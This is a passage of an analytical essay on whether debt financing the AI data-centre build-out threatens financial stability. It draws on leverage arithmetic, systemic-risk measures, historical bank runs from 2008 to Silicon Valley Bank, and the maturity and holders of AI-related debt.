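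The earlier date probably fits the losses better, and the later one fits the government's response. But nearly all Japanese shares fell in 1990, so an observer at the time could not have told from bank share prices alone that the banks were in special trouble. The 2009 definition does not settle the date either, because it is hard to say in which year lending to failing companies became a disruption of financial services. A loss can apparently look contained for years if lenders can avoid recognising it. That possibility matters for AI loans that rarely trade and whose value the lender has to estimate.

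### The conditions to examine

None of the tests sets a threshold for AI financing as a whole, but they point to conditions that anyone can check before a crisis, whether the borrower is a household or a data-centre company. One condition is leverage, which determines how large a loss the owners can bear before their lenders lose money. Another is funding that lenders can withdraw, because a firm that must renew its debts every few days can fail before anyone knows what its assets are worth.

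The official lists include complexity and opacity, but the mortgage collapse suggests two more specific conditions, which are debt that investors wrongly believed to be safe and promises that firms had kept out of their accounts. Shared exposure and links between firms determine how many others suffer from the same loss. The last condition is whether other firms can replace a failing one quickly enough for its customers to carry on, which also affects whether the authorities can let it fail.

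## The size of the loss and the leverage of those who bear it

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and shares on the exchange lost about $5 trillion in value. In April 2008 the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* estimated the losses from the mortgage crisis at $945 billion. Of this, $565 billion came from American home loans and the securities built on them, and the rest came from commercial property, company loans and consumer credit. The losses on shares were about nine times the losses on home loans, yet no large American bank failed in the technology crash, and the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months.

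This puzzle arises partly because the two figures measure different things. The $5 trillion is a fall in the value of shares, and is better compared with the fall in the value of American houses, which also ran to trillions of dollars. The $565 billion is an early estimate of losses on loans. By April 2009, after the panic had deepened the recession and pushed more borrowers into default, the IMF expected losses of $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities. The early mortgage losses are better compared with what lenders lost when the technology boom ended, much of it on telecommunications companies.

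### The telecom defaults of 2001 and 2002

Telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that came years later than they expected. In a speech in November 2002, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, put their worldwide borrowing between 1998 and 2001 at more than $1 trillion. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud. With $107 billion of assets, it was the largest American bankruptcy until Lehman's.

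Companies across all industries defaulted on more than $100 billion of rated bonds in 2001 and about $160 billion in 2002, according to the rating agency Moody's. Telecom companies were the largest source. If investors recovered a third of what they were owed, about the norm at the time, they lost roughly $170 billion over the two years.

Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers held much of this debt. Banks lost money on telecom loans too, but they had bought credit default swaps against many of the loans or sold parts of them to other investors. Greenspan credited these techniques with preventing the failure of any major financial institution. He was largely right about 2002, but officials were wrong to apply the same reasoning to mortgages a few years later.

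### What leverage does to a loss

Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its equity, so the fractional fall in asset value that wipes out the equity is 1 divided by the leverage. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 4, for example, has leverage of 25 and loses all its equity if its assets fall by 4 per cent. Bear Stearns ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Its leverage was therefore about 33, and a 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity.

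A smaller loss does not bankrupt the bank, but it can still reduce lending. Suppose the bank with leverage of 25 loses 1. Its equity falls to 3 and its assets to 99, so its leverage rises to 33. To get back to 25 without raising new capital, it must cut its assets to 75 by selling assets or not renewing loans, for a total reduction of 24. The table shows the same calculation for other firms, each with assets of 100 and a loss of 1.

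| Leverage | Fall in assets that wipes out the owners | Assets the firm must shed after losing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent | 1 |
| 10 | 10 per cent | 9 |
| 25 | 4 per cent | 24 |
| 40 | 2.5 per cent | 39 |

David Greenlaw, Jan Hatzius, Anil Kashyap and Hyun Song Shin applied this reasoning to the mortgage losses in *Leveraged Losses* (2008), presented two weeks before Bear Stearns collapsed. They expected losses of about $400 billion and assigned half of them to American banks, investment banks and other leveraged lenders. They assumed that these lenders would replace half of their losses with new capital and reduce their leverage by 5 per cent, because lenders grow more cautious after a loss. The lenders would then have to shrink their balance sheets by about $2 trillion. Part of this cut would be in their lending to one another, so credit to households and ordinary companies would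 fall by about $1 trillion. The four economists expected this to reduce economic growth by more than one percentage point.

The estimated $200 billion loss is not much larger than the roughly $170 billion that bondholders lost in 2001 and 2002. A pension fund that loses money on WorldCom bonds is poorer, but it has no leverage target to restore, so it does not have to sell other assets.

The estimate that $200 billion in losses would lead lenders to shrink by $2 trillion depends heavily on assumptions about how much capital they would replace and how far they would cut their leverage. If they had replaced every dollar they lost and kept their old leverage, they would not have had to shrink at all. Greenlaw and his colleagues also left out the possibility of a run, so their estimate was too low for what happened in September 2008. But they did explain why a loss that investors could easily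 have absorbed was dangerous for banks.

### Credit-fed bubbles in other countries

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied a much larger sample than two American crashes, using data on share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 countries over about 140 years. They counted a bubble when prices rose well above their trend and then fell by more than 15 per cent within three years. They sorted recessions by whether a bubble in shares or houses had preceded them and whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than average during the expansion. They then tracked output per person for five years after the peak of each expansion.

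Bubbles that grew without a rapid rise in lending did fairly little damage when they burst. When lending had grown quickly, recessions were deeper, recoveries were slower, and a financial crisis was more likely. Housing bubbles fueled by credit did the most harm, leaving output per person several per cent lower five years later. Share bubbles fueled by credit were the next most harmful, so a boom in company shares can do damage even when housing is not involved.

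The result fits the difference between 2000 and 2007, but it is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the study measured bank lending across the whole economy, so it could show that credit was growing quickly during a bubble but not that the loans had financed the bubble. Second, it counted only bank loans, so an AI boom financed with bonds and private credit could look unleveraged by this measure even if it rested on a great deal of debt.

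### Estimating a capital shortfall in advance

A regulator would like to know before a crash which firms would run short of capital in one. Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle proposed an estimate in *SRISK* (2017):

SRISK = k·D − (1 − k)·W·(1 − LRMES)

*D* is the book value of the firm's debts, *W* is the market value of its shares, and *k* is the fraction of its assets that it ought to fund with equity, usually 8 per cent. LRMES (long-run marginal expected shortfall) is the fraction of its share value that the firm would probably lose if the whole stock market fell by 40 per cent over six months. After such a crash, the firm's equity would be *W*(1 − LRMES) and its debts would still be *D*. It would need equity worth *k* times the sum of the two, and SRISK is the equity it would need minus the equity it would have.

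Take two firms that would each lose half of their share value in a crash. The thinly capitalised one has debts of 95 and shares worth 5:

SRISK = 0.08 × 95 − 0.92 × 5 × 0.5 = 7.6 − 2.3 = 5.3

The thickly capitalised one has debts of 80 and shares worth 20:

SRISK = 0.08 × 80 − 0.92 × 20 × 0.5 = 6.4 − 9.2 = −2.8

The second firm's shareholders lose 10, four times as much as the first firm's, but the firm still has spare capital. It would run short only if its shares fell by more than about 65 per cent. Brownlees and Engle calculate the system's total shortfall by adding up each firm's shortfall. They ignore surpluses because a firm with spare capital will not necessarily rescue one that is short of it.

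The main criticism of SRISK is that it relies on share prices, which are highest when a boom is at its most dangerous. If investors double the value of the thinly capitalised firm's shares to 10, its SRISK falls from 5.3 to 3.0, although its loans are no safer. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Sylvain Benoit and colleagues, 2013) found that SRISK ranks firms in much the same order as their debts and leverage do, which a regulator can read from the accounts. SRISK also treats debt due tomorrow like debt due in ten years. It is still useful for expressing a stock-market fall as a shortfall in bank capital.

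### Whether household debt or the panic deepened the recession

Some economists emphasise the leverage of households as well as that of banks. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi argue in *House of Debt* (2014) that household debt was the main reason the recession was so deep. A family that owns a house worth 100 and owes 80 on it loses its whole stake of 20 if the price falls by 20 per cent, since the lender has first claim on the house. Families like this had few other savings, so they cut their spending sharply. Technology shares had mostly belonged to wealthier people with little debt, and American consumer spending kept growing after the 2000 crash.

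Their evidence comes from comparing American counties. Spending fell most where households had lost the most housing wealth and owed the most. Restaurants and shops, which depend on local customers, cut the most jobs in those same counties, while factories that sold to the whole country cut jobs almost everywhere. One would expect this pattern if lower consumer spending caused the job losses. If banks' reluctance to lend had been the cause, there would be less reason for job losses in shops to follow local household debt so closely.

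In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018), written after he left the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke attributes the unusual severity of the downturn to the panic, though he accepts that household debt contributed to the start of the downturn and to the slow recovery. He reduced daily financial data to a few common movements. One reflected worries about housing, another the solvency of banks, and others the panic in short-term funding and in the market for securitised loans. He then tested which best predicted monthly employment, output and spending. The funding and securitisation measures predicted them well, and the housing and solvency measures did much worse.

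A comparison between counties cannot detect harm that a national panic did to every county equally. Bernanke's test relies on timing, but almost everything worsened at once in the autumn of 2008, which makes the causes hard to separate. His conclusion also supports the rescues he had led, though that is no reason to reject it. In *What Happened*, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist (2018) combined both kinds of evidence and found that household debt explains much of the difference between regions, while trouble in the banking system was central to the overall loss of jobs. That seems the most plausible reading because it fits both sets of results.

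If Mian and Sufi are right, a boom in which companies borrow should be less dangerous than one in which households borrow. The losses fall first on shareholders, and companies can go through bankruptcy without forcing households to cut their spending, except those of the workers they lay off. In *Zombies at Large?* (2022), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor returned to their long-run data with Martin Kornejew and found that booms in company debt typically did no lasting damage to the economy. The exceptions were mainly in countries where failing companies survived because bankruptcy was slow or costly.

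American household debt has also fallen, from about 98 per cent of GDP at its peak in 2008 to 66 per cent, according to the economist Furman (2026) in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*. He expects a fall in AI share prices to reduce consumer spending only moderately, because households did not spend much of their gains as prices rose.

Bernanke's account is less reassuring. On his account, a panic depends on how lenders fund themselves, regardless of whether the bad loans went to homeowners or data-centre developers. If he is right, company borrowing is only as safe as the firms that lend the money.

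### How much AI companies spend and borrow

The big technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of their earnings, but their borrowing has risen quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle historically carried much less debt than other American companies (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). By Furman's figures, capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders used up about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95 per cent in the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9 per cent of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

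The Federal Reserve examined this borrowing for the first time in its November 2026 stability report. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing between January and October, about five times as much as in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Such debt made up about 31 per cent of bond borrowing by financially strong companies outside the finance sector in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. The Federal Reserve puts the publicly issued debt outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion and says private deals make the total hard to measure.

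Seven large technology companies account for much of the AI financing. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts their recorded debt at more than $800 billion by midyear, although Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that he expected it to pass that level before the end of the year. The companies have also made more than $3 trillion in commitments that they do not record as debt.

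In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, estimates how the debt breaks down by type.

| Type of AI debt | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds of the five hyperscalers | $520 billion |
| Loans for particular data centres and projects | $250 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
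| Loans to specialist computing companies, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |

These add up to $1,065 billion. The total is close to the Federal Reserve's $1.1 trillion only by chance, since Hepp includes private credit. Nearly half of Hepp's total is the direct debt of very profitable companies, and the riskiest type of debt is the smallest. The private-credit figure is Hepp's estimate, but Aldasoro and colleagues get a similar number, a little over $200 billion, from a commercial database. They calculate that AI companies account for almost 8 per cent of all private-credit loans, and they expect private credit to AI companies to reach between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030.

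How large this boom is depends on the date and on which earlier boom it is compared with. In mid-2025, American spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1 per cent of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the rise was half as large as the increase in technology investment in the 1990s, and less than a fifth as large as Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s or Australia's mining boom. Those ratios are out of date, because the five hyperscalers invested about $380 billion in 2025 and Hepp expects them to invest roughly double that in 2026. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Federal Reserve report, the Fed now thinks that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom.

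The end of such a boom can hurt the economy even if lenders survive it. Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after the booms that Aldasoro and colleagues studied. It slowed most after the dot-com boom, although that was one of the smaller booms.

### The banks' exposure

The largest American bank holding companies have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to the AI build-out, as Lichtenberg reports. The Federal Reserve's total covers loans and other claims on five kinds of borrower:

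- large technology companies
- data-centre developers
- special purpose entities set up for AI projects
- private-credit vehicles
- utilities

This figure is the amount at stake, not a forecast of losses. It overstates the banks' dependence on AI in some respects. A private-credit fund may have lent most of its money to dental practices and software firms, and a utility has millions of other customers. The figure also treats a claim on Microsoft, which could easily repay it, the same as a claim on a developer with a single tenant. But it leaves out smaller American banks and all foreign ones. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concluded in November that an AI correction would do little direct harm to euro area banks, but that losses could reach them through their strong links with funds and insurers.

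The eight largest American banks had about $1 trillion of core capital at the end of 2025, mostly shareholders' money, and about $16 trillion of assets. Their AI exposure is roughly as large as their capital, but a big bank expects to lose only a small fraction of its exposure to any major industry or to housing. The eight banks are also about half as leveraged as Bear Stearns was, with assets about 16 times their capital.

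Banks report capital close to record levels, according to 樊. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* shows a rise in the ratio of tangible common equity to assets, a strict measure that leaves out goodwill. But banks still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate bonds and loans, which grow when long-term rates rise. The annual stress test covers the banks' AI exposures, according to EconoTimes, but it assumes a severe general recession, so passing it is only partial evidence that banks could withstand a slump that starts in AI.

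### Leverage at private-credit funds and insurers

The riskier slices of data-centre debt mostly belong to other lenders, among them high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which are investment funds that lend to businesses and sell shares to the public. Furman finds that business development companies have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of equity. Their leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is therefore about 2, compared with 30 to 40 or more at the firms that held risky mortgage assets before 2008. Such a fund would have to lose about half the value of its assets before its own lenders lost anything.

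Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB reached a similar view in May 2026. American private credit came to about $1.4 trillion, or 4.7 per cent of GDP, at the end of 2024, while subprime mortgages came to $1.5 trillion, or 10.9 per cent of GDP, in 2006. The ECB added that private credit uses little leverage and mostly long-term funding, although several funds have had to limit withdrawals. The comparison slightly understates the current risk, because AI borrowers also use bonds and bank loans that the $1.4 trillion does not include.

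Business development companies also face an AI risk that partly offsets the risk from their data-centre loans. They have lent about $115 billion to software companies, roughly a fifth of all their loans, according to *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin. These borrowers suffer if AI succeeds and replaces their products, whereas data-centre loans go bad if AI falls short of expectations. A fund that holds both is less likely to lose on everything at once, although it still could in a general credit squeeze.

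Insurers are a greater worry because they have much more leverage. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve found that life insurers' leverage was in the top quarter of its historical range, according to Nicolaci da Costa's *Fed Flags High Financial Sector Leverage*. It was still high a year later. Hedge funds, which trade shares and bonds with borrowed money, had the highest leverage since the data began in 2013. Their leverage weakens the analogy with 2000 a little, because some of today's AI shares belong to investors who would have to sell in a crash.

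### An illustrative loss

For a stress test, not as a forecast, Hepp assumes that a severe fall in confidence would reduce the value of AI-related shares by between $10 trillion and $14 trillion, at least twice the dot-com loss in dollars. Hepp calculates that lenders would lose far less, between $60 billion and $140 billion, because a company whose shares have halved can still pay its debts, and a data centre with a sound tenant still collects rent.

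In a harsher case, suppose that credit losses reach $200 billion, almost a fifth of all the debt in Hepp's estimate. Suppose also that private-credit funds bear half of the losses, because they own many of the slices that take losses first, and that the other holders share the rest. Both the total and the split are invented for illustration. With assets of $1.4 trillion and leverage of 2, private-credit funds have about $700 billion of equity to absorb their $100 billion loss. American life insurers have roughly $500 billion of capital.

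| Holder | Assumed loss | Capital | Loss as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-credit funds | $100 billion | $700 billion | 14 per cent |
| Life insurers | $40 billion | $500 billion | 8 per cent |
| Eight largest banks | $30 billion | $1,000 billion | 3 per cent |
| Bond funds and pension funds | $30 billion | savers bear the loss directly | does not apply |

No group as a whole comes near insolvency. The banks could still reduce their lending, for the reason Greenlaw and his colleagues gave. With leverage of 16, banks that lose $30 billion must shrink their assets by $480 billion to keep their leverage from rising, if they raise no new capital. But the eight banks earned more than $150 billion in 2025, so they could replace the lost capital within a few months by keeping their profits instead of paying dividends.

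The table may understate the banks' share of the losses. If they instead lost a tenth of the whole $1 trillion exposure, the loss would be $100 billion, or a tenth of their capital, and they would need to cut their assets by $1.6 trillion to restore their leverage. The banks would survive, and most of a year's profits would cover the loss, but borrowers unconnected to AI could find credit scarce in the meantime. To lose half of their capital, the banks would have to lose half of everything they have lent to technology companies, private-credit funds and utilities, which is hard to imagine without a much broader economic collapse.

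Averages also hide the weakest firms. If a fund with leverage of 2 and an insurer with leverage of 10 each hold a tenth of their assets in risky AI debt, and that debt loses half its value, both lose 5 per cent of their assets. This wipes out 10 per cent of the fund's equity and 50 per cent of the insurer's. Hepp expects insurers owned by private-equity firms to bear more of the permanent losses than traditional insurers, which tend to hold the senior slices. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many insurers have portfolios as concentrated as the one in this example, because private loans seldom trade and an insurer may hold them through funds that its parent company manages.

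## Funding that lenders can withdraw

A firm with enough capital to cover its losses can still run out of cash if it has a maturity mismatch, meaning that it funds long-lived assets with money its lenders can withdraw within days. Bear Stearns still met its supervisor's capital standard in the week it collapsed, but it could no longer renew its loans.

### Why it can be rational to run

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation of runs. In a simple version, a hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank, which invests the 100 in a project. The project doubles the money if it runs to completion, but any part the bank stops early returns only what the bank put in. Twenty depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which twenty. The bank protects depositors against the risk of being among them by paying 1.25 to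 anyone who withdraws early. Those who wait share whatever the rest of the project earns.

| Depositors who withdraw early | The bank pays them | Each depositor who waits receives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 1.88 |
| 60 | 75 | 1.25 |
| 70 | 87.5 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 100 | nothing |

If only the twenty withdraw, the bank can pay everyone. A depositor who does not need the money should wait as long as she expects fewer than 60 people to withdraw. If she expects 70, she should take 1.25 now, even if she is certain that the project is good. If enough depositors expect a run, their withdrawals cause one.

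The choice is even easier for an overnight repo lender. It gives up a day's interest if it withdraws too early, but it may end up with collateral that it cannot sell for what it is owed if it waits too long.

Deposit insurance stops this kind of run because an insured depositor gets repaid whatever other depositors do. A bank can also suspend withdrawals, or borrow from the central bank until its assets mature. In 2007 the lenders in the repo and commercial paper markets had no such insurance, and the investment banks could not routinely borrow from the Federal Reserve.

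The model does not explain why a run starts on one day and not another. Gary Gorton found in *Banking Panics and Business Cycles* (1988) that American panics between 1863 and 1914 tended to follow news of a coming recession rather than occur at random. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner (2005) combined the two ideas in a model where each depositor has slightly different information about the bank, and a run starts once the bank's prospects fall below a certain level. Some banks below that level would have survived if their depositors had stayed. This version fits 2007 well, since lenders had bad news about mortgages but could not tell which borrowers it would ruin.

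### How a rising haircut works as a run

A repo lender protects itself with a haircut, the gap between the value of the collateral and the amount lent against it. The borrower has to fund that gap with its own money:

largest possible holding = equity ÷ haircut

A dealer with equity of 2 can hold 100 of securities at a haircut of 2 per cent, borrowing the other 98. If the haircut rises to 5 per cent, it can hold only 40, and at 20 per cent only 10. At 20 per cent it can borrow only 8, so it has lost 90 of funding even if every lender is willing to renew. To keep all its securities, the dealer would need another 18 of equity, nine times what it has. Otherwise it must sell 90 of them. Hurried sellers get poor prices, and an average discount of little more than 2 per cent on those sales would wipe out its equity.

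Gorton and Andrew Metrick argued in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012) that this was the central event of the crisis. One large dealer's records showed that the average haircut across several kinds of securitised bonds rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 per cent in late 2008, and lenders refused some bonds altogether. Interest rates also rose on bonds with no apparent connection to subprime housing, along with a measure of how much banks feared one another's default. This suggests that investors were worried about the banks holding the bonds as well as the bonds themselves.

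In *Sizing Up Repo* (2014), Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov questioned the scale of the repo run. They collected data on repo lending from the reports of money market funds and securities lenders, two of the main sources of cash for dealers. Lending against private asset-backed securities fell almost to zero, as one would expect in a run. But the fall was only $182 billion, which was small compared with the stock of such securities and the decline in asset-backed commercial paper. The loss of repo still mattered a great deal to the few dealers that relied on it most.

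In *Who Ran on Repo?* (2012), a reply to an earlier version of that paper, Gorton and Metrick argued that most of the lenders who withdrew were outside these data. They pointed to foreign financial institutions, hedge funds and other lightly regulated pools of cash. They estimated that net repo lending to American banks and dealers fell by about $1.3 trillion, or more than half, between mid-2007 and early 2009. That figure covers repo against every kind of collateral, including government bonds, so it doesn't show how much funding mortgage securities lost.

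Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker studied tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank handles the cash and collateral for both sides. *Repo Runs* (2014) shows that haircuts in this market barely moved after July 2008, even for Lehman, whose lenders stopped lending to it instead of demanding larger haircuts. The run on repo therefore took different forms in different parts of the market, and one dealer's haircuts are a poor measure of the whole market. The run was large enough to bring down Bear Stearns and Lehman, but the mortgage business as a whole lost more funding through commercial paper.

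### Commercial paper and money market funds

Daniel Covitz, Nellie Liang and Gustavo Suarez traced that loss in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (2013), using records of the commercial paper that each American programme issued. They counted a programme as suffering a run if more than a tenth of its paper fell due in a week and it sold no new paper. By this measure, investors ran on more than 100 programmes, about a third of the total, within weeks of the first trouble in August 2007. The market shrank by about $350 billion in the last five months of the year. Runs were more common at riskier programmes and at those with weaker support from a bank, so investors distinguished between borrowers even though they had little information about what each one held.

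Money market funds also faced a run after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1 per cent of its assets. Like other money funds, it paid departing investors one dollar a share, which gave them a strong reason to leave early. If a fund has $99 in assets and 100 investors with one share each, and 50 of them withdraw a dollar each, the other 50 are left with $49, or 98 cents a share. If 90 withdraw, the last ten are left with 90 cents a share.

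Investors withdrew $349 billion within a week from prime money market funds, which lent to companies and banks, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Most of this money went to funds that bought only government debt, so it stayed in the financial system but was no longer available to companies. In *Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (2016), Lawrence Schmidt, Allan Timmermann and Russ Wermers compared investors who held the same portfolios through different share classes and found that large institutions left much faster than small savers. Since both groups owned the same assets, the difference probably came from how closely they watched the fund and one another.

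### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, is a good test of whether a bank run requires bad loans. It had invested much of its customers' money in Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but they paid low fixed rates, so their market value fell when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022. By the end of that year, the bank had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and only about $16 billion of equity.

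On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The two amounts came to more than four-fifths of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. About 94 per cent of its deposits had been uninsured, and many of the customers shared venture-capital backers, who told them to withdraw their money.

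Whether the bank was solvent depends on what one assumes about its depositors. If they had left their money there at low interest rates, the bank could have held its bonds until they repaid in full. At market prices, it had almost no equity left. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, by Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, found that 10 per cent of American banks had larger unrecorded losses and 10 per cent had less capital, but only 1 per cent relied more heavily on uninsured money. This is strong evidence that the bank's funding set it apart.

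Two days after the closure, the authorities guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, a New York lender that had also just failed. The Federal Reserve offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds instead of the lower market price. First Republic, another large Californian bank, failed on 1 May, but no recession followed. A firm whose lenders can withdraw their funding can fail in two days. Whether the damage becomes systemic depends on how many other firms have the same weakness and how quickly the authorities act.

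### The maturity of AI debt

AI companies do little overnight borrowing. The table shows how soon investors and lenders can get their money back from each type of funding.

| Type of funding | How soon money can leave | Who must find the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | Mostly after more than five years | The hyperscaler |
| Long project bonds | In instalments over as much as two decades | The vehicle that owns the data centre, out of rent |
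| Construction loans | After a few years, usually in one payment | The developer |
| Chip-backed loans | In instalments over about five years | The computing company |
| Bank credit lines | Borrowers can draw at once | The bank |
| Listed business development companies | Investors can only sell to one another | Nobody at the fund |
| Unlisted business development companies | Usually up to 5 per cent a quarter | The fund, often with a bank loan |
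| Life insurers' market funding | Days to years | The insurer |

Most of the bonds that hyperscalers sold in 2025 had maturities of more than five years, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A bondholder who loses confidence can sell the bond, but the company does not have to repay it any sooner. But American mutual funds own about $1.6 trillion of corporate bonds, according to the Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and their investors can withdraw money on any day. If many do so at once, the funds have to sell bonds, including those of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

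The hyperscalers themselves depend on new loans to keep building, since investment now takes nearly all their cash. Chip makers still pay for their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). If the bond market closed to the hyperscalers, they could cut their spending and keep paying existing lenders for years, so construction firms and equipment suppliers would suffer first.

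There was little sign of such a closure in late 2026. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank, told two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros. But she said that euro area investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly and that the effect on similar companies had been small and temporary. She expected AI borrowing to grow substantially and to involve a wider range of firms. Some of these firms will presumably have weaker finances.

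Some project debt has even longer terms than ordinary company bonds. In October 2025, the vehicle building Meta's data centre in Louisiana sold about $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049. Its lenders can't withdraw their money before then. Meta can leave the lease much earlier, but a guarantee would partly protect the lenders if it did.

### Construction and chip loans

Construction loans carry more refinancing risk because the developer plans to repay them with a new loan once the building is finished. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG were arranging $38 billion of loans for two sites that Oracle would use. The loans would fall due after four years, with options to extend.

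Refinancing a data centre involves arithmetic similar to that of a repo haircut. A developer that owes 80 on a data centre worth 100 can repay the old loan if new lenders will advance 80 per cent of the centre's value. If they will advance only 60 per cent, the developer must find the other 20 itself. It has years to prepare, whereas a repo borrower has hours, and the developer's bank can extend the loan to avoid recording a loss. An extension prevents a sudden default but ties up money the bank had expected to lend to someone else.

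Higher interest rates add to the cost. Developers have about $13.4 billion of fixed-rate dollar debt due in 2027, according to a BloombergNEF estimate reported by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *万亿债务撞上高息再融资！AI基建即将面临“利率冲击波”？* (2026). Refinancing all of it at the bond yields of October 2026 would raise the interest rate by 2.85 percentage points and add at least $380 million a year in interest, even if investors demanded no extra reward for risk. That is a small amount for the sector. But the estimate probably excludes most bank construction loans, because they usually have floating rates, and these are the loans most likely to need replacing within a few years.

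Specialist computing companies borrow against the chips they buy. Lenders often pay out these loans in stages and can refuse the next stage if the company breaches the loan's conditions. A company that has already ordered the chips would then have to find the money elsewhere or cancel the order. Because chips lose value quickly, the loans typically require repayment in instalments, which the company pays from a customer's fees. Lenders generally cannot demand extra cash each time the price of used chips falls, as a repo lender can when the price of a bond falls.

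### Credit lines and the banks behind them

Banks provide credit lines to the vehicles that own data centres and to the private-credit funds that lend to them. The BIS warns that these lines could pass a vehicle's refinancing problems on to the banks. A bank usually cannot cancel a committed line before it expires unless the borrower breaks the terms, but a worried borrower may draw the full amount at once.

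Victoria Ivashina and David Scharfstein found in *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2010) that many companies drew on their credit lines after Lehman failed, some only to be sure of having cash. New loans to large borrowers fell by 47 per cent in the last quarter of 2008, although the drawdowns raised total business loans on banks' books for a while and made it look as if banks were still lending freely. The banks most exposed to drawdowns cut new lending more, while those with more deposits cut it less. If many AI vehicles and credit funds drew on their credit lines at once, loans could therefore become scarcer for other companies even without any defaults.

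American banks look better prepared for a withdrawal of funding than they were in 2008. The Federal Reserve found in May that most held plenty of assets they could sell quickly, and that their use of uninsured deposits was well below its recent peak. Large banks had increased their short-term borrowing from financial markets to about the highest level in a decade, but it was still far below pre-2009 levels. Institutional prime funds, the money market funds most prone to runs, now hold only 3 per cent of the industry's $7.9 trillion. However, other cash funds with similar portfolios hold between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, and the Federal Reserve lacks the data for a more exact estimate.

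### Withdrawals from private-credit funds

Large institutions that invest in private credit usually commit their money for seven to ten years. In recent years fund managers have also raised money from individuals, who want to be able to withdraw it sooner. Unlisted business development companies that raise money continuously had $306 billion of assets and $161 billion of equity by the Federal Reserve's count. Most plan to let investors withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's net value each quarter, but they can refuse withdrawals altogether. Interval funds, which have $80 billion of equity, must meet withdrawal requests until they total at least 5 per cent of net value.

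Withdrawal requests tested these limits in early 2026, after several companies defaulted and worry grew about the funds' loans to software firms. Some funds received requests for much more than 5 per cent, and most managers paid only up to the limit. Withdrawals exceeded new investment for the first time since the funds began. In November the funds were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was still leaving than coming in, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's later report.

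A withdrawal limit slows a run but does not remove the reason for one. If investors ask to withdraw 15 per cent of the fund and it pays out 5 per cent, each receives a third of their request, so an investor has reason to ask for three times as much as they want. The fund also pays them at its own estimate of its loans' value. If that estimate is too high, those who leave early gain at the expense of those who stay, as they did at the Reserve Primary Fund. To protect their reputations, managers may also pay out more than they have to. One large unlisted fund exceeded its limit in early 2026, according to *AI disruption in private credit*.

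The Federal Reserve judged the risk to financial stability limited, because the ten largest of these companies had enough cash and unused bank credit to pay the maximum withdrawals for at least three quarters. *AI disruption in private credit* is less reassuring, citing research by Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, who found that cash and loan repayments usually cannot cover repeated withdrawals of 5 per cent. The two findings are compatible because the Federal Reserve also counted bank credit, which means the funds can keep paying for that long, but largely by borrowing from banks.

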